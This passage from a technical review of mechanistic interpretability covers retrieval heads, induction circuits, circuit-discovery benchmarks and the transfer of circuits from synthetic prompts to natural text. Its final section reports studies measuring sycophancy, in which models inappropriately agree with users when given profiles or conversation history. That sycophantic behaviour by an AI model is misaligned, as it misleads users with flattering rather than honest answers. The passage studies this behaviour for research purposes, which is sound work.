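Indirect object identification meets all the requirements. Its prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", come from a template with slots for names, places and objects, so Mueller and colleagues could generate 40,000 of them.

The earlier experiments on this task showed that the choice of counterpart affects which heads seem important. For example, a head that promotes every name in the prompt would seem important if "Mary" were compared with a name from outside the sentence, but not if "Mary" were compared with "John".

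Induction tasks use prompts made of random tokens. The prompt contains a pair of adjacent tokens and later repeats the first, and the model should predict the second. For example, it should continue "lamp river seven cloud … river" with "seven". Because the tokens are random, knowing English doesn't help. To succeed reliably, the model has to find the earlier "river" and copy the token that followed it.

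Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, made 2,000 such sequences, each 256 tokens long. In a model with 124 million parameters, removing six selected heads lowered accuracy from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6 per cent. Xu concludes that a small induction circuit is causally necessary in every model tested. But the larger models could barely do the task. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right (1.00 per cent), so an ablation could eliminate at most 20 correct answers. Huang's much shorter copying prompts, which GPT-2 small almost always completed correctly, are a better basis for such a claim.

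### Planted sentences and the retrieval-head study

In a third kind of task, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and ask the model about it. One well-known needle is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question is what to do in San Francisco. The researchers know the answer and control where it appears in the document.

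Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find the attention heads that fetch information from long documents. They gave a head credit for a token when two conditions held: the model had just generated a token from the needle, and the head's strongest attention was on that same token in the needle. The retrieval score is

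score = needle tokens credited to the head / tokens in the needle.

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three combinations of needle, question and document. They tested each at 20 document lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten depths, for 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's scores and called heads averaging above 0.1 retrieval heads.

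Only 3 to 6 per cent of the heads in each model passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Further training barely changed which heads scored highly. The correlation between the scores of an original model and its further-trained versions was above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 for models from different families.

The score only measures where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. When more were masked, the model gave fluent but invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

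Wu and colleagues then tried a more realistic task with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer about one paragraph of each. Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2 and 23.1 per cent, while masking random heads had no significant effect. They concluded that question answering on real documents relies heavily on retrieval heads.

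That conclusion is too strong. The articles were real, but each question came from a single paragraph, so the model could still answer by copying a short passage, as it does in the needle test. Even so, masking reduced performance much less than it did on the needle test. Masking also had little effect when the model answered general-knowledge and mathematics questions directly, but it reduced performance substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the model then had to refer back to the question.

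The main result also holds in other models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking retrieval heads destroyed recall in an OLMo model and lowered it from 1.00 to 0.58 in Qwen2.5, while masking random heads changed nothing. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used documents of about 8,000 tokens to find retrieval heads in a model that handles both text and images. Masking those heads lowered accuracy on documents of more than 100,000 tokens to 9.1 per cent for text and to zero for images.

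### Choosing heads with more realistic tasks

Wu and colleagues' score counts only literal copying. For example, the needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who lives in Paris?" The score would not count a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes the answer "Yuki", because the token it attends to is not the token the model generates.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead scored heads by how much attention they directed from the question's words to the relevant passage. They also replaced the planted sentences with 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Only 8 of their top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were among the top 32 by the original method. Masking the new 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, even though those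 heads were chosen without any needles. Masking the original 32 did much less damage.

Zhang and colleagues had used more natural data and also changed the scoring rule, so either could explain the result. To separate the effects of the two changes, they used each set of heads as a search tool and measured how many of the relevant messages its attention picked out.

| How they chose the heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
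|---|---|---|
| Original score, planted sentences | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| New score, planted sentences | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| New score, real search-engine questions | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| New score, chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The new scoring rule alone accounts for 9.0 of the 12.5 points gained in Qwen and 1.9 of the 4.1 gained in Llama. The comparison also favours the chat histories, because the test questions come from the same benchmark.

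Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also kept planted sentences but used questions like the one about Yuki. They measured what a head writes as well as where it attends. The contribution of one token through one head is

contribution = α (u · Wv),

where α is the head's attention to the token, Wv is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to that token, and u is the direction that raises the answer's logit. The head's score is its contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. In their illustration, one head pays the needle 0.30 of its attention but contributes nothing to the answer, while another pays it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

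Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on these questions, measured by overlap with the right answer. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest contributions lowered the score to 0.000, while ablating 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.292. Applying that method to the new questions did not improve it, since ablating the heads it picked lowered the score only to 0.337. Harder questions helped only when the scoring rule could measure what they tested. On two other long-document benchmarks, ablating the highest-contribution heads caused a larger drop than ablating the original or random heads in only half of twelve comparisons.

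These experiments may still understate what the heads do. Gema and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its query vector with an average. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) points out that changing a head's query alters where the head attends but can leave part of its output in place, so removing the output is a stricter test. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen model on finding a record by its place in a list, and removed the outputs of 128 heads chosen for their behaviour on that task. Removing them left accuracy at 10.9 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for random heads.

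### Benchmarks for localisation methods

Because synthetic tasks fix the prompts and the answers, researchers can compare many localisation methods on the same data. Mueller and colleagues used four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The science questions are the most natural, since they come from an existing test. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on up to the whole model, patching everything else with activations from the counterpart prompt. For each size, it computes a version of the faithfulness score that subtracts a baseline,

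faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component patched. The main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, the full model's value, so lower is better.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. On indirect objects, the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four language models, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings. On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18. New entries did well mainly by averaging several methods or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. But methods that did well in one model did not always do well in another. On indirect objects, one new method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

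The benchmark also tests features by checking whether patching them produces a predicted wrong answer. Suppose a researcher believes that certain features represent the carried one in addition. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but patches those features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the researcher is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time in its best layer. Choosing among sparse autoencoder latents gave 55 per cent, no better than choosing among the activation's own dimensions, which gave 58.

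### Models with a known circuit

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses. To check a method against the true mechanism, researchers need models whose circuits they already know.

Training a model on a synthetic task doesn't show which heads perform it. Xu trained a small model six times on children's stories mixed with prompts that contained a secret code and a later request for it. In one version, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing four others there had no effect. In the other five versions, Xu's method picked heads in the last three layers, although in one of these the same four first-layer heads mattered just as much. The training data and design were the same each time, but Xu still had to search for the heads in every version.

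*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces models with known circuits. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights. These weights look nothing like those of an ordinary model, so the researcher trains a second transformer to carry out the same computation in the same components, with more ordinary weights. The InterpBench collection contains 86 models with known circuits, most of them made this way.

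Researchers usually score a method on these models by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Tan and colleagues tested several methods on 16 models. The table gives each method's AUROC, the share of the true circuit it recovers when its own circuit can be no larger than the true one, and its behavioural score from the previous benchmark, where 0 is best. The first two columns of figures are medians and the last is an average.

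| Method | AUROC | True connections recovered | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing connections one at a time (ACDC) | 0.979 | 56% | 0.043 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over several steps | 0.975 | 58% | 0.054 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 59% | 0.168 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.855 | 47% | 0.047 |

A method can have a near-perfect AUROC of 0.98 and still miss two-fifths of the circuit. Suppose a model has 262 connections, 15 of which belong to the circuit. A method ranks nine of those 15 first, then 12 wrong connections, then the other six right ones. Only 72 of the 3,705 pairs of one right and one wrong connection are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.98. Yet the top 15 contain only nine of the circuit's 15 connections.

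A higher behavioural score does not reliably mean a better method. Plain attribution patching preserved behaviour much less well than learning which connections to keep, but it recovered more of the true circuit.

Mueller and colleagues found a sharper conflict in a model they had trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. Patching every connection exactly gave an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings, while attribution patching, which estimates the same effects, got 0.73. Yet in GPT-2 small, exact patching had one of the best behavioural scores, at 0.02. They suggest that exact patching had a low AUROC because it took so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can't predict the effect of removing many together. The result is hard to weigh because it comes from a single model of this kind.

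Success on these models shows that a method can recover a mechanism that has the form the method is designed to find, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary language models. The largest model in Tan and colleagues' test had 1,520 connections, far fewer than even GPT-2 small. Each test model was also trained to do one task with one program, whereas an ordinary model may use several overlapping mechanisms. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to find a unique correct circuit in such a model. The known circuits are also a selected group, because Tan and colleagues trained models on 30 new programs and left out the 21 that failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

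### What templates and filters leave out

Controlled prompts make these experiments possible, but they also limit what researchers can learn from them. In every indirect-object prompt of the form above, the repeated name is also the subject of the second clause, so a head that detects repetition and a head that detects the subject would respond to the same word. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data, which catches methods that depend on particular words. But new names in the same template can't separate repetition from grammatical role. That requires sentences with a different structure and, eventually, text that wasn't written for the experiment.

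Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly also changes the result. When testing features, Mueller and colleagues discard any example where the model gets either the original prompt or its counterpart wrong. This makes the predicted effect of a patch clear but can remove much of the data. GPT-2 XL was right on only 49 per cent of the paired facts that Zhang and Nanda used, so the same rule would have removed at least half of the prompts.

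The prompts a model answers correctly may not be typical of all prompts. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of prompts with a mechanism that always works and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. It answers 80 per cent correctly overall, and the mechanism produces three-quarters of those correct answers. A researcher who studies only correct answers would conclude that the model uses the mechanism 75 per cent of the time, rather than 60. Filtering out wrong answers also removes every case in which the mechanism fails, although these cases could show when the model stops relying on it.

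## Whether components found on synthetic prompts do the same work in natural text

Suppose a researcher has used prompts about Mary and John to find a head that copies names, and now wants to know whether the head matters when the model reads a novel. That involves three separate questions:

- Is it the same component? A new search on sentences from novels may or may not find the head again.
- Does the model need it there? Ablating the head may or may not make the model worse at predicting names in those sentences.
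- Does it do the same job? The head may still copy names, or it may contribute something else.

A head can affect the model's prediction without copying names, and removing a head that does copy names may have little effect if another head takes over. Patching gives the best evidence of whether a head copies names. If it does, replacing its output with its output from a sentence about someone else should make the model predict that person's name.

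### Copying heads on web text

Copying is the simplest behaviour that researchers have studied in both synthetic prompts and natural text. Xu used sequences of random tokens to find induction heads in OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu selected four heads that attended at least 50 times as strongly to the token they should copy as to an average token. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on the random sequences from 4.80 per cent to zero. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30 per cent, so the drop from ablating the selected heads was only 1.4 times as large.

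Xu then ablated the same four heads on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, and measured the model's predictions wherever the next token had appeared earlier in the passage. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. In Pythia-410M, ablating heads found on random tokens also worsened predictions at such positions.

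The heads therefore stood out more clearly in web text than in the sequences Xu used to find them. Xu attributes the weak contrast on random tokens to the many other heads in the same layers that help with copying. The low starting accuracy may also have contributed.

This is good evidence that the model needs these heads in ordinary text, but weaker evidence that it needs them for copying. A word such as "the" has usually appeared earlier in a passage, but a model can often predict it from grammar alone. A stricter test would keep only the positions where the token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair, and would check where the heads attend.

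The size of the contrast is also uncertain, because Xu compared the selected heads with only one random set. In a separate check on the random-token sequences, Xu ablated eight more random sets, matched to a larger group of induction heads. Accuracy ranged from 3.85 to 15.60 per cent in OLMoE, compared with 4.80 per cent in the intact model, and from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent in Pythia-1B, compared with 4.05 per cent in the intact model. Ablating random heads sometimes made a model much more accurate, and Xu could not find out why.

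The same five heads passed Xu's attention test before and after a 124-million-parameter model switched from training on FineWeb to OpenWebText. Both collections are English web text, though, and Xu ran the test on random tokens both times.

### A grammar circuit on new sentences

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested whether a circuit is needed in new sentences and whether it does the same job there. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The model should continue the first with a singular verb and the second with a plural one, whether the noun between the subject and the verb is singular or plural.

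An automatic ranking combined with manual choices produced a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

In the intact model, the log-probability of the right verb was on average 3.48 higher than that of the wrong verb. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced this gap to 0.76, removing (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78 per cent, of it. Patching in the circuit's activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the patch had (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83 per cent, of the full effect. Patching all the other MLP neurons in the studied layers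 and positions instead left the gap almost unchanged, at 3.54.

They then applied the same measurements to other kinds of sentence, without searching for a new circuit.

| Sentences | Example | Gap removed by ablation | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
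| Subject only | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked almost as well on 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia as on the template, but these openings are only partly natural. Yao and colleagues wrote by hand a version of each opening with the opposite grammatical number, changed past-tense verbs to the present, and required the subject and verb to each be a single token. All 80 openings also begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, as in the template. The test therefore shows that the circuit works on real vocabulary and some long phrases, such as "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005", but not that it works on the full variety of real sentence structure.

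Changing the words in the template made little difference. Patching produced 82 per cent of the full effect with 13 new subjects and 85 per cent with 36 new pairs of verbs. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" left the figure between 81 and 88 per cent.

The exception was an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", which lowered the figure to 42 per cent. The model's own preference for the right verb was slightly stronger than before (3.70), so it must have relied more on components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last position work mainly when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase. Adverbs are common in that position in English, so a circuit that looks general on five kinds of sentence can still work poorly on a common one.

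Patching activations between different kinds of sentence gives the most direct evidence that the circuit does the same job in each. When patched into the original template, activations from sentences with a relative clause had 95 to 97 per cent of the full effect, while those from bare subjects such as "The guard" had only 59 per cent. The subject is the last word in the bare prompts, so the model does not have to move information about its grammatical number to a later position.

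These findings apply to one trained model. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 performed most of the function that the head in layer 13 performed later, although the model was already 99 per cent accurate on agreement. The same behaviour can therefore depend on different components at different stages of training, even when tests of the behaviour show little change. Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M each ended with a different leading head.

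### Different circuits for different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly from the same grammatical task. They used a refined form of attribution patching to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

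On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates on indirect object identification and on choosing a later year, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

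Two prompts illustrate the danger. "The senators like to watch television shows and" should be followed by a plural verb, and "The teachers the parent" by a singular one, as in "The teachers the parent likes". (In the caption to the results, the task is labelled indirect object identification, but both prompts test agreement.) The two circuits have 712 and 754 connections and share 164 of them, for a Jaccard index of 164/1,302, or 0.126. This overlap is small but not negligible, since GPT-2 small has roughly 30,000 connections and two random sets of these sizes would share about 18.

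The researchers then ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit. They let the connections in the circuit respond to the prompt and fixed the rest at their values from a corrupted prompt, whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The score is the probability of verbs with the right number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong number.

| What responds to the prompt | "The senators like …" | "The teachers the parent" |
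|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuit for "The teachers the parent" worked fairly well on the other prompt, but using the other prompt's circuit on "The teachers the parent" turned a singular answer into a plural one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the borrowed circuit steering the model towards the wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that the circuit did very little. Everything outside it came from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that carried no useful information would also leave the model with a plural answer. Telling these explanations apart would require the score for the corrupted prompt, which the comparison leaves out.

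The two prompts also require different computations. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word. In the other prompt, that noun is six words back, and the earlier verb "like" also indicates its number. A head that carries number across a sentence is therefore needed much less in the first prompt, as with the bare subjects that Yao and colleagues tested. Both prompts are grammatically "subject-verb agreement", but the model may not process them as one task. Wu and colleagues similarly propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit.

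Low overlap doesn't by itself show that the mechanisms differ, because the Jaccard index counts every connection equally. Two circuits may share the few connections that have most of the effect on the output and differ in hundreds that have very little. Yao and colleagues used a better test of whether a mechanism transfers: they fixed a small set of important components and tested it on new sentences. However, they used a larger model and fewer sentence structures.

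Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to keep most of their weights at zero, since a model with fewer connections might have to reuse one circuit for every template. These models did not seem to do so. On a coding task where the model must close a string with the matching quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in one sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. Making the weights even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also raised the overlap between unrelated tasks by a similar amount.

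### Retrieval heads after training on synthetic and real documents

Developers also use synthetic data to train models. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to handle documents of up to 32,000 tokens, some on real data and others on synthetic data. They then looked for retrieval heads in each copy.

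They used three tasks: finding an answer in one of many paragraphs, combining three facts from different paragraphs, and citing the two documents that support a statement. For each task they built five synthetic versions, ranging from paragraphs written by a language model to lists of random four-character strings. The real data came from existing benchmarks but was also partly artificial. For example, they lengthened the three-fact documents with repeated sentences such as "The grass is green."

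Training on real data usually produced better models than training on synthetic data. On the single-paragraph task, Llama's score for overlap with the right answer was 0.83 after training on real data and at most 0.49 after training on synthetic data. The gap was much smaller for combining facts (0.45 against 0.41) and citing documents (0.81 against 0.79).

The retrieval heads found after training on synthetic data overlapped considerably with those found after training on real data. On the three-fact task, Llama had 129 heads with a retrieval score above zero after training on real data. Of the heads that scored above zero after synthetic training, 76 to 87 per cent were among those 129, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance. But only 45 to 67 per cent of the 129 scored above zero after training on any one synthetic dataset. Some overlap is inevitable because every copy started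 from the same model, and the original retrieval-head study found that further training barely changes which heads score highly.

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether datasets that recovered more of the real-data heads also produced better models. The table gives the rank correlation between the share of heads recovered and performance on the real task.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
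| Answer in one paragraph | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Three linked facts | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Citing documents | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Each correlation rests on fewer than ten datasets. The researchers had trained only the attention heads of these models. When they trained all parts of Llama instead, the correlations became 0.60, 0.36 and 0.58, so the correlation for citing documents was no longer perfect and the order of the tasks changed.

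The three-fact task shows particularly clearly that recovering the same heads is not enough for good performance on the real task. Training Llama on random strings recovered 67 per cent of the real-data heads, more than any other synthetic version, but the model scored only 0.32 on the real task. A more realistic version recovered 66 per cent and scored 0.41.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the shared heads worked equally well in both models by copying the heads' outputs from the real-data model into the synthetic-data model while both read the same document. In the most striking case, this raised the score of Llama trained on random strings from 0.48 to 0.73 on the single-paragraph task. Copying outputs from the same number of heads used only by the real-data model lowered the score to 0.43, and copying outputs from random heads gave 0.50. The synthetic data had apparently trained the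 right heads but left them, or the layers that feed them, poorly adapted to real documents.

This pattern does not always hold. For Llama, patching the shared heads beat both alternatives in 10 of 15 comparisons with synthetic data. In one of the others, patching random heads raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70, while patching the shared heads raised it only to 0.51. When the researchers trained all parts of the model, the shared heads gave the best result in six settings and the heads used only by the real-data model in seven. Patching a head also copies the effects of everything earlier in the other model, so even random heads can carry useful information.

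### Moving a task vector between templates

Researchers can also test transfer without identifying particular heads. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used function vectors, which should make a model do a task when added to its activations on a prompt without worked examples. Nadaf calculated each vector by averaging the model's activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without them.

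The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, so a vector from "The opposite of hot is" could be added to a prompt such as "antonym(hot) =". This gave 4,032 ordered pairs of different templates across all the models and tasks. The table gives some results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Accuracy, same template | Accuracy, different template |
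|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Capital cities | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Past tenses | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Most vectors lost little accuracy when Nadaf moved them to a new template, and the template's style made no detectable difference. When transfer failed, it was usually because the vector was already weak on the template it came from. A vector's accuracy on its own template had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on others. The Spanish result, the largest loss in this model, came mainly from a few templates that had produced weak vectors.

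The similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer. After Nadaf accounted for the task, the angle between the vectors explained at most another 1.1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Two templates can therefore produce rather different directions that have the same effect, or similar directions of which only one works. Overlap between circuits may likewise be a poor guide to whether they have the same effect.

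These results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they may seem. Nadaf reported the best accuracy across all the layers and strengths tried, which makes success more likely. As with other steering experiments, success doesn't show that the model normally uses the same direction. Every template was a short, constructed prompt that named or described the task, so the experiment tests changes in wording, not natural text.

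### Why some findings transfer better than others

Copying and subject-verb agreement have given the clearest positive results, probably because there are few ways to do them. To copy a token, the model has to find its earlier occurrence, and to choose a verb, it usually has to carry the subject's number forward. Tasks composed of several steps allow more solutions. Xu summarises unpublished work in which different families of models relied mainly on different attention patterns for indirect object identification and other composed tasks.

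Real tasks that sound alike can also use different heads. Zhao and colleagues found that, in Llama, the heads' retrieval scores for single-paragraph and three-fact questions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. They also scored heads on a document citation task, by whether each head attended to the passage that supports the statement. These scores had similarities of only 0.15 and 0.28 with those for the other two tasks. The heads that copy an answer may differ from those that recognise a paraphrase, even though both help a model retrieve information.

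Averaging over prompts can make a circuit look more general than it is. Suppose ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 2 on half of the templates and has no effect on the rest, while ablating head B lowers it by 0.9 on all of them. The average effect is 1.0 for head A and 0.9 for head B, so A ranks first even though only B matters on every template. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting each variation of their template separately. The average effect of patching over the six variations was about 78 per cent, and reporting only that average would have hidden the failure with adverbs.

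Scores on single prompts can be very noisy. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 27 per cent of the full model's effect, but when they made the circuit larger, the error rose to about 80 times the full model's effect. They found that such extreme values mostly occur when the full model's effect is close to zero, which is a problem for any normalised score. Averaging within each template and comparing the averages reduces this noise without hiding differences between templates.

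The strength of each result also depends on its controls. On web text, Xu compared the heads with others from the same layers, which rules out the possibility that any heads in those layers would matter as much. Yao and colleagues showed that the other neurons had little effect, but only on the original template. For the pair of prompts whose answer reversed, Wu and colleagues could have used random circuits with about 712 connections as a control. If those also scored near −0.224, it would mean that the borrowed circuit had only failed to carry the subject's number. If they scored well above that, it would support the claim that the borrowed circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb.

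## Locating personalisation with constructed users and conversations

Real conversations rarely come in the matched pairs that patching requires, so researchers who study personalisation usually construct the user. They write a profile or a conversation, then a second version with one thing changed. They can then compare the model's answers to the two versions to see whether there is an effect to locate before patching any activations.

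### Changing the profile or the conversation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They used profiles with ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. When they inverted the preference, so that a user who had favoured option A now favoured option B, 94.8 per cent of responses flipped. The content of the preference therefore matters, not just the presence of a profile.

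Another result from the same study seems to conflict with this. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different user contexts. Of these queries, 57.8 per cent produced sycophantic answers in at least three-quarters of the contexts, and only 5.5 per cent did so in a quarter or fewer. Both results can hold if nearly any profile makes a model lean towards the user and the stated preference determines the direction.

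The inversion test measures only the total effect of the preference, so it can't rule out that the model is simply copying the favoured option from the profile into its answer. It also doesn't estimate how often profiles distort answers in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to bring out sycophancy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) varied the profile and the conversation separately. They generated 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic users, each message designed to elicit agreement with a claim the model should challenge. They sent the messages to 14 models under 13 conditions, with or without a one-paragraph profile and with or without about 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with sending the message alone.

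| Conversation before the message | No profile | User's own profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| The user's own conversation | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| Another person's conversation | +2.2 | +5.0 |

A profile had much effect only if it belonged to the right user. Another person's profile raised the rate by 0.3 points, which could be chance. But someone else's conversation had at least as much effect as the user's own. This may be because each message suited its user, so the right profile was also the most relevant to the message. Making the conversation more personal didn't increase the effect. When only about a tenth of the tokens were personal and the rest were technical questions, the rate still rose by 2.4 points.

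These results affect the choice of conversations to patch between when looking for the components that carry information about a user. The user's own conversation and another person's differ by only 0.5 points in their effect on agreement, so patching between them would leave almost no difference to locate. The user's conversation and the technical one differ by 3.2 points, but patching between them could find components that respond to anyone's personal conversation.

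The effects also aren't additive. The profile raised the rate by 7.0 points alone but by only 1.8 after the user's own conversation, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the same information. Ablating a component that reads the profile could therefore seem to have little effect when the conversation is also available, much as ablating one of two redundant heads does. Wang and colleagues found a weaker overlap between profiles and retrieved memories. On their five-point scale, a profile lowered resistance to sycophancy by 2.08 points and memories by 0.56, but together they lowered it by 2.31, less than the sum of 2.64.

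The right profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A researcher should measure this increase before patching, because if a model barely responds to the profile, there is very little for patching to explain.

### Patching a stated opinion and an assigned persona

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes patching between prompts with and without a user's opinion. In a Llama model, copying a late layer's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent. Copying it the other way raised sycophancy to 47 per cent. This shows that the opinion affects the answer through that layer's activation, but no whole-layer patch can show in which layer the effect arises. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes a similar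 gap in earlier work, which had not identified the individual components that carry a stated opinion or tested whether different forms of opinion use the same ones.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, searched for individual components, but with personas assigned to the model. Their instructions had the form "You are an Asian student", with 16 possible words in the position of "Asian". The words, each a single token, were four names of ethnic or national groups, four colours, four compliments such as "sharp", and four insults such as "dumb".

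The model then answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark as each persona. For patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas, including some with the neutral "helpful assistant". They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the first persona and incorrectly as the second. The table shows how many such questions there were for four pairs in Llama-3.2-1B, and how many had the opposite result.

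| Pair | Only the first persona correct (used) | Only the second persona correct (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| Helpful assistant, Asian student | 262 | 227 |
| Helpful assistant, White student | 300 | 246 |

The model got only 27 more questions right as a good student than as a bad one. It was probably nearly undecided on most of the selected questions, so a small disturbance could change its answer.

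Poonia and Jain used denoising, copying activations from the first persona's run into the second's. They scored each patch by the rise in the correct answer's logit minus the average rise across all four answers. Like the logit difference, this score is unaffected by any change that raises all four logits equally.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP only at the persona word had nearly as much effect as patching it at every position. Only MLPs near the end of the network had direct effects, so the early ones must act through later layers. Several influential heads in the middle layers attended more strongly to words for ethnic groups than to other personas. Their attention fell when Poonia and Jain replaced early MLP activations with those from the run with "good". They conclude that early MLPs turn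 the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers use to shape the answer.

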